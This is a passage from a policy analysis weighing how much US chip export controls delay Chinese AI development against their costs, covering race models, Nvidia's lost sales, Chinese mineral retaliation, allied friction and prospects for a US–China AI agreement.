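Amodei proposed slowing AI development, not halting it. He wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments then to try to coordinate with China. He also wanted to keep the chip controls so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic leads its competitors commercially and is preparing to sell shares to the public. An industry-wide slowdown might help it keep its lead.

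A lead sets a limit on how far a country can slow down before a rival catches up. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed, while the follower continues at full speed. The follower catches up after L/(1 − s) months. In that time the leader has given up

(1 − s) × L/(1 − s) = L months of progress.

A leader that is L months ahead therefore gains L months in total, whether it stops completely or slows down a little for longer. With a seven-month lead it gains seven months, and it would need a lead of 12 to 24 months to gain Amodei's extra year or two.

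Chinese developers might also slow down if American ones did, however, because they learn so much from American models. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the present US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies that China would advance at roughly half its normal speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones.

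Three months of extra lead from chip controls would let the United States halt AI development for another six months if China advanced at half speed during the halt, but for only another three if China kept its full speed.

A less drastic option is to keep developing AI but devote more compute to safety. By the lag formula, with methods improving sixfold a year, diverting a quarter of American compute would shorten the lead by about 1.3 months, and diverting half would shorten it by about three. The delay from the chip controls might therefore allow a very large safety effort without making the lead shorter than it would have been without the controls. The actual loss may be larger, because the formula leaves out the effect of running fewer experiments.

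Most proposed safety rules would use up much less of the lead than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates their effect on the race at 1–2%. If that means a 2% loss of compute, the lead would shrink by less than three days. The AI Futures Project wants far stronger rules. One of its options would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for improving their models.

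Anthropic's own steps have used little time so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would stop companies from using a much stronger new model to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed a pre-training run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these measures would achieve.

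| Measure | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

These projections come from an uncertain model, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the first effect. Even so, a short delay to one training run seems to do little if the company's researchers continue all their other work.

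The main disagreement is over how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that competent developers can make AI safe. In a hypothetical example, the AI Futures Project assumes that careful regulation within the United States might cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. Given numbers like these, someone who shares the group's fears would see a few extra months as useful but nowhere near enough.

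### When a larger lead makes the leader more careful

A developer with a longer lead can be more careful without being overtaken, but it may use the lead to race further ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a competitor wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

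Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Doing so pays if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. To put this in months, suppose full precautions would delay the leader by 12 months, the lower end of Amodei's range. The table shows the chance that the winner's AI is safe.

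| Lead over the nearest competitor | Losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% |

In this model, extending a lead from three months to six makes a great difference, while extending it from 12 to 24 makes none. Anthropic defends the controls with similar reasoning, arguing that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed".

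But the lead that matters in the model is over the *nearest* competitor, which for an American developer is usually another American developer. If that competitor is two weeks behind and e = 1, the leader's AI is safe only 4% of the time, however far behind China is. American companies may mind losing to each other less than losing to China, which would raise that percentage. Still, chip controls don't widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, so the extra time is unlikely to make either company much more careful unless they coordinate or the government sets rules for both. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

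Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, so the controls may have another benefit if a shortage of chips keeps some developers out of the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, although few of them could have afforded a frontier model. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its competitor is close has a stronger reason to cut precautions.

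The model may understate the danger from followers, because it treats only the winner's AI as dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and they took more risks when they fell behind. If Chinese developers react in the same way, controls could make American companies more careful and Chinese ones less so. Companies may not behave like people playing a game, but a careless follower could still do serious harm with an AI that is months behind the best.

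### Military and economic advantage

Anthropic expects the largest benefits if the American lead grows to 12 to 24 months by 2028, although an advantage in compute alone would probably give only the lower end of that range. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American developers make an advance as large as Mythos Preview was in 2026, and China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. American systems spread through the world economy, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting them faster at home and selling cheap AI services abroad.

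The military value of a lead depends on how quickly armed forces can use a new model. Anthropic says "weeks, not years" could be enough for a government to field a new capability for finding software flaws or coordinating drones. If so, a seven-month lead would give the leader several months of exclusive use. Fielding a capability that quickly is plausible for cyber operations and for software on drones that an army already owns, but much less plausible for new aircraft or ships. These take years to order and build, and by then the rival may have an equally good model.

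In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models is supposed to become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. Anthropic's paper doesn't explain this step in much detail. A lead in models seems much easier to turn into an advantage in cyber operations, where the model performs most of the tasks, than in a conventional war.

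Faster adoption can bring more economic benefit than a better model. Suppose American companies get a new model seven months before Chinese ones but need four years to put it to full use, while Chinese companies need three. The Chinese companies would finish after 43 months and the American ones after 48. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models this way. For now, American developers are well ahead commercially. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most Chinese developers give their best models away.

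If American developers slow down to test their models until Chinese developers catch up, they no longer have a lead to use for military or commercial advantage. Anthropic's paper presents safety and advantage as benefits of the same lead, but a government would have to decide how much of the lead to use for each.

### Bargaining with Beijing

An international agreement could provide far more time than the controls themselves. The AI Futures Project estimates that a slowdown in the United States alone could gain at most a year or so, while an agreement with China could gain years and possibly decades. The controls' effect on the chance of an agreement may therefore matter more than the delay they cause directly. If an agreement would slow AI by five years, raising or lowering its probability by five percentage points changes the expected delay by three months, so controls that made an agreement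 five points less likely would cancel out three months of the delay they cause directly.

It is unclear whether the controls make a deal with China more or less likely. Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead, because China would then have more reason to cooperate. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both sides. But the United States can't threaten to cut off sales it has already stopped, only offer to resume them.

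A moderate lead may be better for bargaining than a very large one. A follower that has almost caught up may try to win rather than bargain. If the follower is very far behind, the leader may see no need to offer it anything. With a moderate lead, the leader could share some of its technology in return for restraint.

Racing can also damage the relationship needed for a deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research, and that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington increases the risk of conflict, including over Taiwan.

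Export controls have not so far prevented all cooperation with China. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline between the two countries. But neither government welcomed Amodei's proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

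Negotiations could also outlast the lead. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons took two and a half years. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, negotiate, and resume work if the talks fail. His group estimates that China would catch up after about a year of such a pause. The two sides would therefore have to negotiate much faster than the Americans and Soviets did, or the United States would have to begin talks before pausing.

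### If AI speeds up AI research, or levels off

A lead of a few months would matter more if AI systems began to do much of the work of developing their successors. Suppose AI makes American developers' research four times as fast, and Chinese developers reach the same point seven months later. By then, the Americans will have made progress that would have taken 28 months at the old speed. The lag is still seven months, because Chinese research is now four times as fast too, but the difference in capability is four times as large as a seven-month lag would have produced before. If research keeps accelerating, that difference keeps growing.

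Anthropic expects something like this, and thinks a lead in compute would also become a lead in methods. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work in 18 months. Three months of delay would then be a sixth of that period. But faster progress is also the main reason to slow down, so the leader would gain the most from racing ahead when doing so was most dangerous.

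If progress levels off instead, followers catch up and the lead disappears. In February 2026 Mark MacCarthy used this possibility to defend Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). His argument has three main steps:

1. The strictest controls made sense if superintelligence was only a few years away and required the best American chips, because the first country to get there might gain a permanent advantage.
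2. Progress from larger models had stalled, leading models were becoming hard to tell apart, and further gains would come from useful applications.
3. Strict controls would therefore bring little benefit, while they shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and left it to Chinese suppliers.

The second step looks weaker now because progress has not stalled. Between March and July 2026, the best American models went from never completing a simulated attack on a company network to succeeding in most attempts, and Epoch AI's index of capabilities has continued to rise. This does not prove that superintelligence is near, and Amodei's company has a stake in his claim that AI is now accelerating its own development.

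Mythos Preview can find software flaws that attackers would like to exploit, though it is not superintelligent. Delaying similar models gives software companies time to fix them, even if AI never gets much better.

The first step of MacCarthy's argument holds up. The case for the strictest possible controls relies heavily on the idea that a short, well-timed lead could permanently decide the outcome. If AI progress levels off, a delay of a few months still helps defenders but has no such lasting effect, so American chipmakers' lost sales matter more in comparison.

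## What the delay costs

Lost sales are the easiest cost of the controls to count. The controls may also provoke Chinese retaliation, annoy allies and damage talks about AI risks, and these harms are much harder to quantify.

### Nvidia's lost sales in China

Nvidia's sales to China at first grew under the controls. They exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, while the company could still sell the A800 and H800. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue at roughly 13%, a figure that seems to predate the H20 restriction of April 2025. Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion in the autumn quarter of 2024, so 13% would be about $4.6 billion, or about $18 billion a year at that rate.

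Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell steeply in 2025. By October, Jensen Huang was saying that it had gone from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). In its latest forecast, Nvidia expects $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 and assumes no sales of data-centre computing to China, Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports.

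Huang has called China a $50 billion AI market that is "effectively closed" to American companies, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If he meant $50 billion a year, the figure is an upper limit on Nvidia's annual loss, because Chinese companies would win some of those sales even in an open market.

Lifting the American rules would recover only part of the lost sales, because Beijing also restricts purchases. By mid-May 2026 Nvidia had shipped no H200s to the ten Chinese buyers that Washington had approved. In August Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Nvidia itself also stopped shipping H200s to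 China that month, during the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his return.

Critics also argue that lower revenue leads to less research, which would slow the leader as well as the follower. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips.

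Losing Chinese customers is unlikely to have made Nvidia cut research, because the company has so much spare cash. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported total operating expenses, including research, of $5.8 billion and an operating profit of $36 billion. It had returned $37 billion to shareholders in nine months, and a year later it returned $28.1 billion in a single quarter. Smaller suppliers may be less able to absorb lost sales. The New York Fed study found that profits and employment fell at American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls.

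### The scarcity reply

Supporters of the controls reply that Nvidia can sell the same chips to somebody else. In November 2025 Huang himself said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". When customers are queuing, a chip that doesn't go to Shanghai goes to Texas or Paris for about the same price. The net loss is then

sales blocked × (1 − share that other customers buy instead).

Blocking $50 billion of chip sales costs Nvidia $5 billion in revenue if other customers buy 90% of those chips, and the full $50 billion if they buy none.

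Nvidia's growth suggests that other customers have taken most of the chips China would have bought. Its quarterly revenue rose from $57 billion in autumn 2025 to $115.8 billion in autumn 2026. That increase, in a single quarter's revenue, was larger than Huang's figure for the entire Chinese market. Many of the extra chips went to American data centres, so in a shortage the controls also leave more compute for the leader. Nvidia probably still loses something, since Chinese buyers would bid prices up, but American AI companies would pay much of that increase.

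The reply doesn't hold for chips that only Chinese customers want. Nvidia designed the H20 for them, and it reported a $5.5 billion charge after the US government restricted the chip with little warning.

The reply would also be wrong once Nvidia could make more chips than the rest of the world would buy at current prices. Shorter waiting times, discounts and unsold stock would be early signs. New factories and memory plants could create this surplus gradually, and a fall in AI investment could create it within months.

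Nvidia seems to expect strong demand for at least another year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company's commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, with the latest increase mostly due to long-term contracts for memory. Nvidia expects to take delivery of $203 billion of this in the financial year that ends in January 2028. If demand fell before then, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it couldn't use, and the loss of sales to China would hurt it far more than it does now.

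### Influence in China and third countries

Huang also argues that selling to China makes it dependent on American technology. The investor Louis-Vincent Gave compared this approach to a drug dealer's, since Nvidia would "hook" China and then have power over it. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, wrote in January 2026 that China would build its own chip industry whether or not it could buy American chips. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases suggest he is right about China's intentions.

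A more serious worry is that third countries will turn to Chinese suppliers. ITIF made this case against the AI diffusion rule, but the US government dropped the rule before its caps took effect, so nobody knows how the capped countries would have responded.

For now, Huawei has few chips to export because it can't meet demand at home. If it exported the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, Chinese developers would lose more than a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Exports on that scale would win Beijing some influence abroad but slow China's own AI companies.

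Huawei's chips may not be a bargain either. ITIF relayed a forecast that the Ascend 910C would match the H100's performance at 60–70% of the price, but DeepSeek's researchers measured only 60% of the H100's performance. At that level, a buyer would pay about the same as for an H100, or up to 17% more, per unit of computing and would have to use less mature software. This could change if Chinese production overtakes domestic demand, which Bernstein expects in 2028.

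Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips, probably because of their price and open weights rather than chip controls. The controls may even slow the models' spread.

American influence can also shrink without China gaining any. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that Washington's unpredictability gives friendly governments a reason not to entrust their security to AI systems they don't control, and sees the growth of national AI programmes as a sign of this. June's order against Anthropic's models, issued after the article, must have strengthened that concern.

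### China's retaliation

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of several minerals. According to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony (The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026)). Factories need these minerals to make products such as chips, satellites and weapons.

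Some of its measures respond to chip controls much more clearly than others.

| Date | Chinese measure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Wider US controls on chip technology and equipment |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths | US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Broader rare-earth controls | A US rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries, during a trade war |
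| November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | The US rule on overseas data centres |

Most observers saw the 2024 ban as a response to chip policy, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China would probably have imposed the April 2025 controls without any chip rules. The new rare-earth measures of October 2025 are harder to classify. No more than eleven days earlier, China was protesting against an American rule that extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries more than half owned by listed companies. BOL's *China acusa EUA de ampliar sanções e ameaçar cadeias globais* (2025) reports that China's commerce ministry promised to take the measures needed to defend Chinese interests. But the two countries were already fighting over tariffs.

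These controls gave Beijing leverage and helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. The two presidents agreed to a truce that October, and China suspended many of its measures the following month. But in May 2026 its rare-earth exports were still about 50% below their earlier level, according to Tech Times.

The truce seems to include an unwritten bargain, described in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and Beijing would keep exporting critical minerals. When BIS issued the data-centre rule on 16 November, China said it violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the 2024 ban expire on 27 November, but it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

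The United States has not yet lost any mineral supplies because of the November rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" and still had many options, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The wider truce expires on 10 January. If China retaliates then, it may be impossible to tell how much of its response is due to chips, because Washington also announced plans on 25 November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

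Retaliating would hurt China too, because mineral controls encourage other countries to open mines and refineries, much as chip controls encourage China to build chip factories. President Trump has issued several orders to speed up American mining, and in November he promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on any single foreign supplier. But new mines take years to build, so China's leverage is likely to last for some time.

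### Friction with allies and the five licensed countries

Dutch and Japanese companies bear a large part of the cost of the equipment controls because they make many of the machines China wants. ITIF, which opposes broad chip restrictions, supports these controls but accepts that they are costly for allied toolmakers. Allies also risk angering China. When Japan added Chinese companies to its export watch list in September 2025, Beijing demanded that it stop.

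Chatham House is more concerned about sudden changes in American policy. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule and allowed H200 sales, while Congress was working on tighter controls. A company in the Netherlands, Taiwan or Japan may have to decide on a new factory years before it opens. If the company gives up Chinese customers to comply with American policy, the next administration may let an American competitor sell to them again.

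The November 2026 rule creates a different grievance in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because its licence requirement for those countries largely exempts American buyers. A Malaysian data-centre company has to wait for approval when an American competitor nearby may not. If the Malaysian company waited three months for 10,000 H100s that it could rent out continuously at $3 an hour each, it would lose about $65 million in revenue.

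These countries also risk losing Chinese tenants and the investment those tenants attracted. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that Nvidia had already cut off about half its Asian buyers in July and told data-centre operators to get more than half their business from non-Chinese customers. It also reports that Malaysia and Singapore have stepped up their checks on shipments, so at least two of the five governments are helping with enforcement. How long they keep helping may depend on how quickly BIS approves ordinary orders.

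### Do controls make an AI agreement less likely?

The United States and China started talking about AI while the controls were in force. In September 2026, Berkowitz (2026) reported that they had agreed to a dialogue, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to United Daily News, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first talks that month, agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents and later set the next round for 27 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

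Export controls may hurt cooperation partly by reducing trust. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council thinks they upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan. China Daily, a state newspaper, accused Washington in an editorial of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. Chinese officials may find it harder to defend an agreement at home if the other party is trying to hold back their country's AI industry.

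But Trump and Xi still met three days after BIS issued the November rule. China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This is only weak evidence against the strongest version of the argument, because neither promise required either country to give anything up. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also points out that no written statement included the agreement on military AI. The leaders might have agreed to more without the rule.

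Controls could also help by giving Washington something to offer Beijing. The unwritten bargain over minerals shows that Beijing will make concessions in return for American restraint, though so far Washington has used that restraint to secure minerals rather than AI safety.

Chatham House criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It argues that chips are becoming less of a bottleneck as algorithms improve and smugglers find ways around the rules. It proposes combining chip controls with limits on the compute available for training powerful models, restrictions on how people can query them, and checks on who uses them through the cloud. Its argument mainly concerns how well controls delay China, and less their value in a negotiation, which depends on how much Beijing wants the concession.

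Beijing showed little interest in H200s when Washington offered them, but protested strongly when Washington restricted chip rentals. China would therefore probably value an offer to relax the rental rule more than an offer of older processors. That offer would also suit the United States better, because it can end a rental more easily than it can reverse a sale.

Beijing would also have to trust Washington to keep its side of the deal. A new rule issued days before a summit makes that harder, because China considered the rule a breach of earlier understandings. Zhou alluded to the problem, saying that Beijing recognises that different American agencies have "different practices".

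The larger obstacle to a serious agreement is that neither government seems to want one. Trump used the November summit to reject "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and China has shown no interest in Amodei's proposed slowdown. As long as that is true, chip controls probably barely affect the chance of an agreement. If both governments became frightened enough to negotiate, the controls could matter a great deal, but it isn't clear whether they would help or hurt.

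### The risk of sabotage

A rival that can't catch up or get a deal might try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would see another country's bid for a decisive lead in AI as a threat to their survival, because the leader might use its AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A threatened state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack the power supply to data centres and eventually bomb the centres themselves.

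"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which each state holds back from seeking an AI monopoly because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this view, an export control that helps the leader pull far ahead may end up slowing the leader down by provoking sabotage.

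For example, if a successful attack would set American developers back by 12 months, controls that raised the chance of an attack succeeding by five percentage points would reduce the expected American lead by 0.6 months. An increase of 25 points would cancel out a three-month delay to the rival.

An increase that large seems unlikely at present. China would trail even without the controls, and an extra three months is not obviously decisive. A state that attacked American data centres would also risk a war. The argument is stronger if the lead is 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic hopes, or if AI is rapidly improving itself and a few months could settle the outcome. A larger lead could therefore increase both the benefits of the controls and the danger of sabotage.

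### A break-even price for a month of delay

The break-even price is what a month of delay would have to be worth to justify the controls:

(lost profit + cost of retaliation + other costs) ÷ months of delay.

The controls have to stay in force to keep the rival behind schedule, so one year's costs maintain a given delay for one year. The table uses Huang's figure of $50 billion for the value of blocked sales and Nvidia's gross profit margin of about 75%. The $50 billion cost of retaliation is invented for illustration.

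| Situation | Cost per year | Price of each month if the delay is 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others buy 90% of the chips, no retaliation | $3.75 billion | $3.75 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Others buy none of the chips, no retaliation | $37.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Others buy none of the chips, $50 billion of retaliation | $87.5 billion | $87.5 billion | $29 billion | $15 billion |

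The table's three-month column matches the rough estimate for chip controls. The six-month column understates the cost, because a delay that long probably requires the equipment controls as well, and the table leaves out toolmakers' losses.

If the only benefit of delay were a smaller chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, a month of delay costing $1.25 billion would have to lower that chance by one in 8,000 to break even. A month costing $12.5 billion would have to lower it by one in 800, and a month costing $29 billion by about one in 340.

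Most of the inputs are uncertain, and some are unknown.

| Input | What is known about it |
|---|---|
| Blocked sales | Huang's figure is for the whole market, and Beijing would block some sales anyway |
| Share that others buy | Probably high in 2026, but it would fall quickly in a glut |
| Cost of retaliation | No new measures since the November rule, and no reliable dollar estimate |
| Allies' losses | Real, but spread across many companies and hard to separate from other causes |
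| Months of delay | About three for chip controls, from a simple model |
| Value of a month | Depends on how dangerous AI is and what people do with the time |
| Effect on an AI agreement | Could be positive or negative |

The last of these could outweigh all the others. If controls made the five-year agreement in the last section's example two percentage points less likely, the expected delay would fall by 1.2 months, from three to 1.8, and the price in the second row would rise from $12.5 billion to about $21 billion per month of delay. If they made the agreement two points more likely, the expected delay would rise to 4.2 months and the price would fall to about $9 billion.
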